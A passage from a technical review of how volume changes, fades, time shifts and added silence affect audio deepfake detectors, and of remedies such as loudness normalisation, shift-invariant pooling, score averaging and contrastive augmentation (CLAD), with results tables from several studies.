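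This inference assumes that the two studies used similar RawNet2 weights, which is plausible but not certain. If it is right, the near-zero effect applies to circular shifts, which add no silence and remove no speech. The effect may not be near zero for a delay that brings silence into the window, or a new crop that brings in different words. The shortest shift tested was a tenth of a second, so the result also may not hold for shifts of a few samples.

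### Tests on newer detectors

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test current detectors on a uniform volume change or a time shift of the whole clip. Most robustness benchmarks focus on edits that change the sound more. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors, five of them built on pretrained audio models. Their 18 edits include noise, filters, changes of pitch and speed, and several kinds of compression, but not a uniform volume change or a time shift. The closest edit replaces 10% to 50% of the clip with silence, which removes speech as well as adding a pause.

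Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared 12 detectors on five collections, using pitch shifts, filtering, noise, coarser rounding of the samples, and distortions computed specifically to mislead a network. *Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds that the audio processing in real-time calls significantly affects detection.

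*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) reports equal error rates (EERs) under 24 edits for detectors with HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM front ends. The average EERs were between 12.8% and 14.8%, but strong noise raised the EER to 31% for HuBERT and 36% for wav2vec 2.0. Removing everything below 2.5 kHz raised it to 71% for WavLM, which means fakes tended to score higher than genuine speech.

For a commercial detector in use, the main risk may be flagging genuine speech as fake rather than missing fakes. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe an automated search for everyday edits that change the verdict of their own company's detector. The 100 largest changes in score all made genuine recordings look fake. They started from only four genuine and four spoofed clips and report no result for volume alone, so the study can't show how often lowering the volume would cause this error.

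Rubio and colleagues ran the closest thing to a recent test of volume alone, and their XLS-R detectors responded little to reductions of up to 7 dB. Similarly, AASIST2's FAR rose only slightly at −6 dB in VoiceWukong. Evidence on the effect of a 20 dB reduction still comes mainly from Wu and colleagues' four detectors, none of which has a pretrained front end.

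## Normalisation and network design that reduce sensitivity

The detectors that made many errors after a 20 dB reduction probably received the waveform at the level stored in the file. Designers can remove this dependence on level with a calculation that works for any recording, even one unlike the training data. Similar remedies exist for time shifts, but they cover fewer cases.

### Dividing by the level of the whole recording

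The simplest remedy is to measure the level M of a recording x and divide every sample by it. There are three common measures:

- peak: M(x) = the largest |x[n]|
- root mean square (RMS): M(x) = √(average of x[n]²)
- loudness: M(x) = 10^(L/20), where L = −0.691 + 10·log₁₀(z)

The loudness formula comes from the broadcasting standard BS.1770, whose current version is the International Telecommunication Union's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023). For a single channel, z is the average squared sample after a filter that weakens very low frequencies and boosts high ones. The calculation uses overlapping 400-millisecond blocks. It leaves out blocks with a loudness below −70, and then any block more than 10 dB below the average of those that remain.

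For a constant positive gain g, each measure satisfies M(g·x) = g·M(x), so the gain cancels:

g·x / M(g·x) = g·x / (g·M(x)) = x / M(x)

Loudness has a small exception, because the limit of −70 stays fixed when the gain changes. Turning a recording down can therefore exclude faint blocks that counted before. This rarely matters, because the second rule usually excludes those blocks anyway.

The three measures respond differently to other changes. Suppose a clip holds four seconds of steady speech with an RMS of 0.05 and a peak of 0.3. The table shows how much stronger or weaker the speech is in the changed clip than in the original, after both are normalised. The fade rises linearly for two seconds and falls for two, and its row gives the level in the middle of the clip.

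| Change to the clip | Peak | RMS | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.1 | 0 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| One-sample click of 0.9 | −9.5 dB | −0.02 dB | about 0 dB |
| Four seconds of digital silence added | 0 dB | +3.0 dB | about 0 dB |
| Fade over the whole clip | about 0 dB | +4.8 dB | +3.9 dB |

A single click sets the peak, so peak normalisation turns all the speech down. Added silence lowers the RMS, so RMS normalisation turns the speech up. Loudness normalisation is little affected by either, because a click carries little energy and its rules exclude silent blocks from the measurement.

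None of the three can undo the fade, because dividing every sample by the same number leaves the ends weaker than the middle. Wu and colleagues also conclude that input normalisation can reduce the effect of a change of volume, but that fades remain a significant challenge for current detectors.

Normalisation also has to be part of training. Adding it to a finished detector changes the level of nearly every recording, including unedited ones, while the detector's biases and stored averages still fit the old levels. Normalisation may also make detection worse, as it did in RawNet2, but a small loss of accuracy on unedited speech may be acceptable if recording levels vary.

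### Subtracting the mean log spectrum

In a logarithmic spectrogram a gain adds the same constant to every value, so subtraction does the work of division. Vrysis, Thoidis and colleagues (2021), in *PERSA+*, describe a method that subtracts one mean from a whole patch of spectrogram with T frames and F frequency bands:

S′[t, f] = log S[t, f] − (1/TF) · Σ log S

Per-sample normalisation, called PERSA, subtracts the mean of a whole log-spectrogram patch from each value in it. A gain shifts each value and the mean by the same amount, so the result, S′, stays the same as long as no value is near the numerical floor. The recommended patch length is half a second to five seconds, so that the subtraction doesn't flatten the natural rise and fall of the sound.

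Subtracting a separate mean for each frequency band would also cancel a gain, along with the fixed colouring of a microphone or telephone line. But it would remove the recording's average spectrum, which PERSA keeps and which may contain evidence of synthesis.

Vrysis and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network that sorts clips into speech, music and other sounds. They made a second version of the data by turning clips down at random by 0, 10, 20 or 30 dB, and a third by also adding interfering sounds. PERSA+ extends the method by adding artificial noise, here 9 dB below the signal, before the logarithm. The noise scales with the signal, so the gain still cancels. PCEN (per-channel energy normalisation), an older alternative, replaces the logarithm with a form of automatic gain control that divides the energy in each band by a running average of its recent values. The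 table gives accuracy.

| Front end | Original levels | Random levels | Interfering sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm only | 86.2% | 79.8% | 58.9% |
| PERSA | 87.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% |
| PERSA+ | 85.9% | 85.7% | 75.8% |
| PCEN | 84.4% | 85.1% | 73.9% |

Random levels lowered the plain logarithm's score by 6.4 points and the others' by about one point at most. Differences of a point or two mean little, since results typically varied by several points between the three parts of the data. PERSA's drop of 1.2 points probably comes from this variation or the numerical floor, because the subtraction cancels a gain exactly.

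PERSA has the same weakness against a fade as dividing by the RMS, because it subtracts only one number. PCEN should do better because its running average follows slow changes in level.

### Ratios and short frames

An older idea from speech enhancement, the removal of background noise, is to give the network ratios instead of levels. Rehr and Gerkmann (2017), in *Normalized Features for Improving the Generalization of DNN Based Speech Enhancement*, divided the energy at each frequency by an estimate of the background noise there:

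γ = |Y|² / N

A gain of g multiplies both the energy |Y|² and the noise estimate N by g², so their ratio stays the same. The second ratio used, of estimated speech energy to estimated noise energy, is also unchanged by gain.

The networks were trained on speech with peak levels from −26 to −3 dB and tested at five levels from −6 to −40 dB. Automatic scores for quality and intelligibility were the same at every level when the networks used the ratios, but varied with level when they used ordinary logarithmic spectra, even though the training speech had covered most of the tested range. The ratios also shortened training from 28 or 29 passes through the data to between 20 and 23.

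In principle, the ratios could also cancel a fade, which weakens the speech and the noise together, if the noise estimate adjusts quickly enough. They suit noisy recordings better than synthetic speech, because if a clip's background is digital silence, the noise estimate approaches zero and the ratio becomes very large.

The most direct treatment of fades is to normalise every short frame separately. Sadok and colleagues did this in 2026 for the neural codecs whose sensitivity to level they had measured. Their method, the Equalizer, works in four steps:

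1. Cut the waveform into overlapping frames, 40 milliseconds long for the codecs EnCodec and DAC.
2. Compute each frame's gain, the square root of its summed squares, and divide the frame by it.
3. Join the normalised frames into a new waveform of nearly constant energy and pass it to the codec.
4. Store the gains separately, and use them to restore the original rise and fall after decoding.

Equalising the waveform before encoding avoids the weakness of DAC's own normalisation, which comes after the encoder. Sadok and colleagues also distinguish their method from automatic gain control, which adjusts the level smoothly over time, and from the non-streaming version of EnCodec, which normalises one-second segments. A second of speech contains several syllables, so its frames can still differ greatly in level.

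Each codec was retrained on equalised speech. EnCodec then scored 2.74 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, at all five input levels tested from −12 dB to +12 dB. Without equalisation, it scored at most 2.61. BigCodec scored 2.46 at all five levels, compared with at most 2.22 without equalisation. Separating gain from shape therefore improved quality even at the level used in training. In a listening test, most listeners also judged the equalised versions closer to the original whenever the input level differed from the training level.

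This method would nearly remove a two-second linear fade, because half a second into the fade, the gain changes by only about 0.7 dB across a 40-millisecond frame. But the method also removes the natural difference between loud and quiet sounds. Room noise 40 dB below the speech comes out as strong as the speech, while exact zeros remain zeros. Equalisation could therefore make it easier for a detector to distinguish a real pause from digital silence, and so strengthen the silence cue rather than weaken it. The tests covered only codecs, so the effect on deepfake detection is unknown.

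### Smoothing before subsampling

Zhang inserted a small fixed smoothing filter into max pooling, between taking the maxima and discarding every second value, to reduce aliasing.

Take the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with its end joined to its beginning. Ordinary pooling in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, or 1, 1, 1, 1 after a shift of one place, and the average jumps from 0.5 to 1. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ in the smoothing filter, the two outputs become

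0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75

Both now average 0.75, but their individual values still differ, and the next layer can turn that into a difference in the average. If it subtracts 0.75 and applies a ReLU, the first sequence becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, identify this as the reason smoothing can't give complete invariance, however strong the filter.

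The improvement from smoothing is still large. Zhang trained an image network on small photographs and compared its labels for two randomly shifted copies of each picture. The labels agreed 88.1% of the time without smoothing and 98.1% with the widest smoothing filter. Accuracy on unshifted pictures also rose, from 91.6% to 93.0%, which surprised Zhang because smoothing removes information. When the training pictures were shifted too, the filter raised agreement from 96.6% to 98.8% but no longer improved accuracy.

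Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, went further by replacing ReLUs with polynomial activation functions, which allow the filters to remove aliasing completely. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that ordinary image networks remain sensitive to shifts even when they average over all positions at the end. Their accuracy rises and falls periodically as the picture moves, with a period equal to the pooling width.

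### Choosing which samples to keep

Chaman and Dokmanić took a different approach, which they call *adaptive polyphase sampling*. A layer with a stride of 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions. Ordinary networks always keep the same set, and a shift of one place moves the signal from one set to the other. Adaptive sampling lets the signal determine the choice. For a stride of s, the layer

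1. forms the s candidate sequences that start at positions 0, 1, …, s − 1 and take every s-th value,
2. computes the energy of each candidate, for example its sum of squares, and
3. keeps the candidate with the most energy.

The table follows a short sequence and a copy shifted circularly by one place, with a stride of 2.

| Step | Original | One place later |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 3, 1, 5, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 5, 0 |
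| Even positions (energy) | 0, 1, 0 (1) | 2, 3, 5 (38) |
| Odd positions (energy) | 3, 5, 2 (38) | 0, 1, 0 (1) |
| Ordinary subsampling keeps | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Adaptive sampling keeps | 3, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 5 |

The two adaptive outputs contain the same values in rotated order. Later convolutions and ReLUs preserve that match, and an average at the end makes the results identical. The choice of candidate also does not change when a change of volume reaches the layer as a pure rescaling, because every candidate's energy is multiplied by the same factor.

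On the collection of small photographs that Zhang used, the network ResNet-18 gave a picture and its circularly shifted copy the same label 90.9% of the time with ordinary subsampling and 100% of the time with adaptive sampling, which also raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%. The design guarantees this agreement, so it was perfect even before training. It also stayed perfect on upside-down pictures, where agreement fell to 89.2% for a smoothed network and 84.9% for one trained on shifted pictures.

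These results depend on circular shifts and on filters that wrap round at the edges. When Chaman and Dokmanić instead padded each picture with zeros and cropped it at random, agreement was 95.1% with either adaptive sampling or the strongest smoothing filter, and 96.3% with both. Small differences at the edges spread inwards with every layer, so sampling was no longer the main problem.

The selection may also be less stable for audio. Over a four-second window, speech falls about equally on even and odd positions, so the candidates often have nearly equal energy. A small change at one edge could then change which candidate a layer selects, and therefore all the values it passes on. Exact ties were rare in images, affecting at most 10 of 50,000, but near ties may be more common in long recordings.

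Michaeli and colleagues also point out that adaptive sampling gives no guarantee for shifts by a fraction of a position. Editing a 16 kHz file shifts the audio by whole samples. But a one-sample delay at 48 kHz becomes a third of a sample after conversion to 16 kHz, and a microphone recording can start at any point between samples.

### Sound event classification with modified pooling

Fonseca and colleagues applied both remedies to audio in 2021. They used FSD50K, a collection of more than 51,000 clips totalling over 100 hours, with labels from 200 classes. Their basic network had 1.2 million weights and took one-second spectrogram patches of 101 frames and 96 frequency bands. It had four blocks of convolutions with max pooling between them, and the researchers changed only the pooling. Some versions used fixed smoothing filters like Zhang's, others learned the filter weights, and others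 used adaptive sampling.

The accuracy measure was mean average precision. Each class gets a score, which is 1 when the network ranks every clip that contains that sound above every clip that doesn't, and the scores are averaged over the classes.

| Pooling | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.457 |
| Fixed smoothing, 5 × 5 | 0.476 |
| Adaptive sampling | 0.480 |
| Learned smoothing and adaptive sampling | 0.484 |

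The adaptive version in the table chose the candidate with the largest sum of absolute values. Using the sum of squares instead gave a score of only 0.460. The combination in the last row raised the score from 0.523 to 0.541 in a network with four times as many weights, trained on mixtures of clips. At the time, 0.541 was the best published result for networks trained on FSD50K alone.

The stability test used 1,000 clips with a single label and moved the one-second patch by one, three or five frames. The table shows how often the top label stayed the same and the average change in that label's probability.

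| Shift | Same label, ordinary | Same label, modified | Change in probability, ordinary | Change in probability, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 82.0% | 92.5% | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 30 ms | 75.2% | 87.2% | 0.106 | 0.048 |
| 50 ms | 74.0% | 83.2% | 0.110 | 0.062 |

Moving the patch is a more realistic test than a circular shift, because it brings in new sound at one edge and loses some at the other. After a 10-millisecond shift, the modified network changed its label less than half as often as the ordinary one, but still did so for about one clip in thirteen. The patch always moved by whole frames, so the test leaves out the effect of cutting the waveform into different frames.

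Resistance to time shifts may not explain the gain in accuracy. Smoothing only across frequency gave almost the full benefit, with scores up to 0.480. Smoothing only across time gave 0.469 to 0.472, no better than the 0.472 of a network with the same extra pooling inside its blocks and no smoothing. Protecting a detector against time shifts may therefore not make it more accurate on unshifted speech.

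Learned filters increased the number of weights by half a percent, adaptive sampling added none, and both needed only a little extra computation.

Since then, Yamamoto and Okusa have modified the patches in spectrogram transformers to address aliasing, but this reduced drift only when combined with a new training method. *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification* (2025) uses adaptive sampling in a network for one-dimensional signals other than audio. None of these studies tests a deepfake detector.

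### Averaging scores over several offsets

Operators can reduce sensitivity to shifts without changing the network, by scoring the same recording at K different offsets and averaging:

average score = (1/K) · [f(x shifted by d₁) + … + f(x shifted by d_K)]

The earlier 4 kHz tone shows why this works. A layer that kept every fourth sample produced an average of 0, −1, 0 or 1, depending on the delay. Averaging these four values gives 0, whatever the delay of the original. In general, if a circular shift by the network's total stride leaves the score unchanged, averaging the score over every offset within one stride makes the result exactly invariant to circular shifts.

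For wav2vec 2.0, whose strides multiply to 320, that would mean running the network 320 times, and edge effects and positional encoding would still keep its scores from meeting the condition exactly. Using a few offsets would take less computation but give only partial protection.

Averaging scores from windows at longer offsets makes a detector less sensitive to re-cropping. A ten-second recording contains seven four-second windows that start one second apart. Cutting the first second removes one window and leaves the other six unchanged, whereas a detector that uses only the first four seconds would have a quarter of its input replaced. Fonseca and colleagues averaged over one-second patches that overlapped by half. A ten-second clip then needs 19 patches instead of 10, which nearly doubles the computation. However, averaging dilutes brief evidence. If one window in seven contains an obvious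 glitch and scores −5 while the rest score 2, the average is 1.

Overlapping windows repeat much of the same computation. *Don't Think It Twice* (2024) describes how a network for live signals can reuse results from one window in the next, but pooling allows exact reuse only if the pooling positions in the two windows line up. Offsets that are multiples of the stride therefore need the least computation, but they do not reduce aliasing. Reuse also fails when a layer normalises over the whole window or relates every position to every other, as pretrained speech models do.

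### Evidence lost to invariance

A detector can be invariant and still perform badly. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the extreme example of a network that always outputs zeros, which is perfectly invariant but useless. Each remedy discards information that might have helped to tell real speech from fake.

Normalising away a constant gain loses little information. Dividing a recording by its peak removes only the overall level, which anyone can change with a volume control. Differences of level within the recording remain, and they can be real evidence. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes a deepfake detector that uses six features of the voice, including jitter and shimmer, which are small variations in length and strength, respectively, between one cycle of the vocal cords and the next. Shimmer compares cycles within the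 same recording, so a constant gain barely affects it.

Frame-by-frame equalisation discards much more, including the drop in level towards the end of a sentence and how much quieter a breath is than the vowel beside it. It would leave most of the shimmer, because a 40-millisecond frame holds about five cycles of a voice at 120 Hz. A designer could pass the stored gains to the detector as a separate input, but that would make the detector sensitive to fades again.

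Smoothing and added noise can hide fainter evidence. Vrysis and colleagues developed PERSA+ after a speaker recognition network unexpectedly reached over 95% accuracy, when they had struggled to get above 60%. A software bug had put identical values into the spectrograms of each file, more than 90 dB below full scale, and the network was recognising files by these marks. Noise that covered the marks would have helped, but a speech generator may leave traces just as faint, and covering those would remove the evidence a detector needs.

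The exact guarantees of shift invariance apply only to circular shifts. A detector that met them for every length of shift would give the same score to a sentence and to a version with its halves swapped, even though the swapped version would sound strange to a listener. The guarantees do not cover more ordinary shifts, which bring in different speech when the audio is re-cropped or add silence when the gap is filled with zeros. A detector that had learned from ASVspoof 2019 to treat silence as a sign of genuine speech could still do so with perfect subsampling.

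## Training detectors to ignore volume and timing

A formula can cancel a constant gain exactly. Fades, the automatic volume control in a phone call and crops that bring in different words are harder to cancel this way, so developers mostly handle them through augmentation. They add edited copies of the training recordings with the labels unchanged, and training adjusts the network's weights until it classifies the copies correctly too. This requires no change to the network's design, but unlike a formula, it doesn't guarantee that an edit will leave the output unchanged.

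### Augmentation and the range it covers

Training searches for weights that make the average *loss* small. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output for a recording gets further from the correct label. Augmentation extends the average to edits:

objective = average of loss(f(Tx), label of x) over recordings x and random edits T

Gains that the program never draws don't affect this average. Suppose a network computes a single feature, which equals 4g for genuine speech and g for fake speech at a gain of g. The network accepts a clip as genuine if the feature exceeds 2, which is correct for every gain between 0.5 and 2. If training draws gains from 0.6 to 1.5, the network makes no errors, so training changes it little. But at a gain of 0.1, the feature equals 0.4 for genuine speech, and the network rejects it.

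If training used gains from 0.1 to 1, no fixed threshold would work, because the first feature would be 0.4 for the quietest genuine speech and 1 for fake speech at full volume. The network would need more information, such as a second feature that equals the gain g for both classes. It could then accept clips whose first feature is more than twice the second, which works at any volume. Training on a wide range of edits can therefore lead a network to learn a rule that holds everywhere, but it may still learn one that holds only within that range.

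The distribution of the gains matters as well as their limits. If the program draws gains evenly between 0.1 and 1, only 11% fall below 0.2, compared with 30% if it draws them evenly in decibels over the same range.

Even within the range of changes used in training, augmentation teaches a detector to give the correct label, not equal scores. Suppose a detector's "bona fide" output exceeds its "spoofed" output by 8 for a genuine clip and by 3 for a quieter copy. The usual loss is 0.0003 for the original and 0.05 for the copy, so training does little to bring the two scores closer. An operator who has set the threshold at 5 would accept the original and reject the copy.

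### Random silence and the silence shortcut

Augmentation can also weaken a shortcut, but only if it breaks the link between the cue and the label. For the earlier example of a long opening silence, the table shows how much the silence or its absence would add to the score after training on clips edited in each of three ways.

| Change to the training clips | Genuine with silence | Spoofed with silence | Score for silence | Score for no silence |
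|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Trim a random half | 40% | 5% | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| Add silence to a random half | 90% | 55% | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Trim all, then add silence to a random half | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Random trimming gives the network examples of genuine clips without silence, but a long silence is still eight times as common among genuine clips as among spoofed ones. This may be one reason a detector that Rubio and colleagues trained with trimmed copies still accepted more fakes after they added silence. Only the approach in the last row removes this cue, and only if the added silence resembles natural silence, because a network can easily distinguish exact zeros from room noise.

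### How CLAD compares edited copies

In CLAD, Wu and colleagues train a network to label clips correctly and to give two edited copies of the same clip similar features. The encoder is AASIST without its last layer, and they train it in two stages.

For each training clip, the program draws random edits twice, from a list that includes volume changes, fades, time shifts, noise and echoes. One copy goes through the encoder and gives a feature vector q. The other goes through a second encoder with the same architecture and gives a vector k. A queue stores the k vectors of the last 6,144 clips for comparison. The *contrastive loss* is small when q points in nearly the same direction as the k of its own clip and in different directions from those in the queue:

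contrastive loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(qᵢ·kᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/τ) ]

Here N is the number of clips in a batch (24) and qᵢ·kᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two copies of clip i. The sum over j covers the queue and, in the standard form of this loss, the matching copy too. The constant τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. If the matching copy has a similarity of 0.9 and every entry in the queue has 0.5, the loss is about 3.1, and it drops to about 0.02 if the similarities in the queue fall to 0.

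The queue keeps the network from giving every clip the same vector. If the network did this, all edited copies would match perfectly, but they would match the vectors in the queue equally well, so the loss would be high.

Stored vectors are comparable with new ones only if the encoder that produced them changes slowly. The program therefore updates this second encoder from the main one instead of training it directly. After each step, it sets every weight in the second encoder to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the corresponding weight in the main encoder.

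The contrastive loss ignores labels, so it pushes genuine clips away from one another as readily as from fakes. Wu and colleagues found that the resulting features clustered poorly. They added a *length loss*, on the reasoning that genuine recordings resemble one another more than fakes from different generators do:

length loss = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ yᵢ · w · ‖qᵢ‖ + (1 − yᵢ) · max(m − ‖qᵢ‖, 0) ]

The label yᵢ is 1 for genuine clips and 0 for fakes, and ‖qᵢ‖ is the length of the clip's vector. A genuine clip adds to the loss in proportion to the length of its vector, so training moves the vector towards the origin. A fake adds to the loss only if its vector is shorter than the margin m, which is set to 4. The weight w on genuine clips is 9, close to the ratio of fakes to genuine clips in the training set. A vector of length 1 therefore adds 9 to the loss if the clip is genuine and 3 if it is fake.

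Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the two losses don't directly conflict. The program adds them, with double weight on the length loss, and trains the encoder for 150 passes through the data. In the second stage, it adds a single linear layer that turns the vector into a score and trains for another 10 passes using the labels.

Using a vector's length to detect fakes would be risky if the network were trained only on unedited clips. In a network that only rescaled its input, turning down a fake's volume would shorten its vector and make it look genuine. CLAD applies the length loss to edited clips, and this trains the network to give quiet fakes long vectors too.

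### CLAD against plain augmentation

CLAD's false acceptance rate (FAR) was 0.06% at a gain of 0.1, compared with 9.12% for the published AASIST. To find out how much of this difference came from the edits alone, Wu and colleagues trained AASIST with the same edits as plain augmentation. They also trained versions with only one of the two new losses. The table gives FARs with each version's threshold set on unedited audio.

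| Version | Unedited | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 0.1 | Half-sine fade | 1 s shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AASIST | 0.83% | 1.49% | 9.12% | 31.22% | 0.75% |
| Plain augmentation | 3.02% | 4.80% | 0.19% | 11.47% | 2.06% |
| Contrastive loss only | 4.36% | 1.09% | 0.03% | 1.95% | 3.79% |
| Length loss only | 2.00% | 13.87% | 2.24% | 4.43% | 2.92% |
| CLAD | 1.11% | 0.70% | 0.06% | 0.81% | 0.93% |

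Plain augmentation nearly eliminated false acceptances at a gain of 0.1 and cut those under the fade by almost two thirds. But it more than tripled the false acceptance rate on unedited fakes and did worse than the published AASIST at a gain of 0.5. The contrastive loss accounts for most of CLAD's consistency under changes of level, and the length loss restores accuracy on unedited speech. Each version has only one set of results, and AASIST's error rate varies between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

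Time shifts gave training almost nothing to correct, and no version in the table improved on the published AASIST.

The method also works with other encoders. With RawNet2, it reduced the FAR from 36.62% to 0.36% at a gain of 0.1 and from 30.42% to 7.08% under the half-sine fade. It also improved the result on unedited audio. With Res-TSSDNet, it reduced the FAR under the same fade from 11.55% to 0.86% but raised it from 1.63% to 3.00% on unedited audio.

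However, CLAD's scores still change with volume. It accepted about 710 of the 63,882 unedited fakes but only about 40 at a gain of 0.1, so the quiet versions must have scored lower. Wu and colleagues edited only the fakes, so their figures can't show how CLAD treats a genuine speaker with a weak microphone.

### Training without one of the edits

A user may apply an edit that the developers didn't anticipate. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues trained eight more versions of CLAD, each without one of eight kinds of edit, and tested each version on the kind it lacked. They counted white noise and environmental noise as separate kinds.

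Without volume changes in training, the FAR at a gain of 0.1 was 7.39% in the paper's table (7.19% in its text), not much better than the published AASIST's 9.12%. Training on the other seven kinds of edit, which included fades, apparently did little to help the network handle a constant reduction in level.

The version trained without fades, however, had a FAR of 6.19% under the half-sine fade, far below AASIST's 31.22%. Training on constant gains may have helped, since a fade's gain is nearly constant over any short stretch. The version trained without time shifts had a FAR of 0.87% after a one-second shift, about the same as the version trained with them.

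The comparison is noisy. The seven versions trained on volume changes had FARs from 0.49% to 4.25% at a gain of 0.1, while the complete CLAD had 0.06%. Either the mixture of edits matters a great deal or results vary considerably between training runs. The gap between 7.39% and 9.12% is too small to show that CLAD's other training helped at all with volume.

The paper doesn't give the range of gains that CLAD drew from in training, so it is unclear whether 0.1 was at the edge of that range or well inside it.

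### CLAD on VoiceWukong

CLAD had an EER of 1.11% on unedited ASVspoof 2019 clips. When Yan and colleagues later ran it on VoiceWukong, its EER was 20.00% in English and 33.05% in Chinese. The English result was the second best of the 12 detectors, behind AASIST2 at 13.50%. CLAD also did better than the published AASIST, which had EERs of 28.16% in English and 51.88% in Chinese.

Most of this difference appears even without the edits. CLAD correctly labelled only 85.3% of the unedited English clips in VoiceWukong and 68.7% of the Chinese ones. The collection includes speech from generators unfamiliar to CLAD and has a different sampling rate from its training data. Training CLAD to ignore a list of edits didn't teach it to recognise new kinds of fake speech.

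Yan and colleagues also edited genuine clips, so we can check how often detectors reject them. The table gives FARs and false rejection rates (FRRs) for English, calculated from the paper's accuracies and F1 scores with the formula used earlier. The fades cover 30% of the clip at each end.

| Edit | CLAD: FAR | CLAD: FRR | AASIST: FAR | AASIST: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 6.5% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
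| Gain of 0.5 | 24.2% | 4.2% | 37.8% | 3.9% |
| Linear fade | 25.2% | 4.5% | 45.4% | 3.7% |
| Logarithmic fade | 46.8% | 10.3% | 72.6% | 2.8% |

Halving the amplitude moved scores slightly towards "genuine" in both detectors, and CLAD's FAR rose about half as much as AASIST's. CLAD was also much more robust to the linear fade. But its FAR doubled under the logarithmic fade, even though its training had included fades with that name. If the two studies use different curves under that name, a detector can fail on a type of edit it was trained on because the curve has a different shape.

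### Retraining in DeePen

Müller and colleagues tested plain augmentation with the 17 edits in their DeePen benchmark. They trained a detector with a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 front end on ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD in several ways: without edits, with one edit at a time, with all 17, and with a selection of nine. Each result is an average over five training runs.

On ASVspoof 2019, training with all the edits raised average accuracy from 82.0% to 94.9%. The average includes the unedited clips, for which accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points from 99.4%. On MLAAD, the average rose by 14.6 points.

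Retraining raised accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 clips with amplitude modulation, the edit closest to a change of volume, by 15.1 points to 97.3%. The improvement came entirely from genuine clips, on which accuracy rose from 64.4% to 98.2%. These figures imply that accuracy on modulated fakes fell from 100% to about 96%. Before retraining, the detector labelled every modulated fake correctly partly because it tended to label any modulated clip fake. After retraining, it no longer treated modulation as a sign of fakery, so it needed other evidence, which it sometimes lacked.

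For silence added before the speech, by contrast, retraining with edited copies raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, because it was already 98.3%. The publicly released version of the same detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, had recognised only 74% of ASVspoof fakes after this edit. The new version also trained on MLAAD, which probably made it rely less on silence even before the edited copies were added, although the released version had also used a different set of training distortions. For this cue, changing the training data seems to have helped more than adding edited copies.

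Training a detector on one kind of edit can improve its accuracy on another, but the gain depends on the edits. Training on time-stretched speech, which is sped up or slowed down, improved accuracy on pitch-shifted speech by 24.1 points, slightly more than training on pitch shifts did. Training on modulation improved accuracy on modulated speech by 14.7 points, while no other single edit improved it by more than 5.8.

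Müller and colleagues used these results to choose the nine edits. They kept an edit if training on it gave the best result against at least one test edit and improved accuracy on that test edit by at least five points. The nine included modulation but not added silence. Training on these nine raised the average by 12.6 points, almost as much as training on all 17.

These figures are for familiar edits, because the training and test clips had edits of random strength from the same ranges. Even so, accuracy after retraining was about 80% for pitch shifts and 85% for time stretching. DeePen also leaves out constant gains and whole-clip shifts.

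Developers can also repeat this cycle with an automated search such as *Proteus*. Müller and colleagues at Resemble AI, which sells the detector they tested, add the most harmful edits from the search to the training data, then run the search again on the retrained detector. They don't report error rates from before and after retraining.

### Aligning features across phone-call processing

Comparing two copies of a clip is harder when an edit changes the timing unevenly. Software for online calls typically removes echoes, suppresses noise, adjusts the volume automatically and then cuts out silence. If it removes half a second of silence from the middle of a clip, everything after the cut shifts earlier by 25 of XLS-R's 20-millisecond steps, while everything before it stays in place. Comparing the original and processed features step by step would then pair different sounds after the cut.

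*Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* proposes a more flexible way to compare a clip with its processed copy. During training, both pass through the same XLS-R encoder. For each vector in one version, an attention layer finds the most relevant vectors in the other and combines them into a match. A vowel at step 60 in the original can therefore match the same vowel at step 35 in the copy. The *time loss* is one minus the cosine similarity between each version's features and their matches from the other version, averaged over both directions.

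The researchers added a *frequency loss*, which compares the two versions' patterns of similarity among features instead of the features' exact values. It uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when the patterns agree and doesn't change if all the features of one version grow by the same factor. The full objective is

loss = classification loss (original) + classification loss (processed) + 0.3 · (time loss + (1 − CKA))

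The classification losses prevent the network from treating all clips alike. A weight much larger than 0.3 made detection worse. The comparison layers are used only in training, so the finished detector needs no extra computation and no original clip for comparison.

To test the method, the researchers added echoes and noise to ASVspoof 2019 clips and ran them through WebRTC, widely used software for online calls. The table gives EERs for a detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST. Each column includes the processing in the columns to its left.

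| Training | Unprocessed | Noise suppression | Volume control | Silence removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 0.23% | 5.81% | 12.70% | 22.20% |
| Processed clips | 7.06% | 9.75% | 9.12% | 11.84% |
| Both (plain augmentation) | 0.52% | 6.31% | 7.15% | 17.39% |
| Both, with the two new losses | 0.55% | 3.91% | 4.84% | 9.78% |

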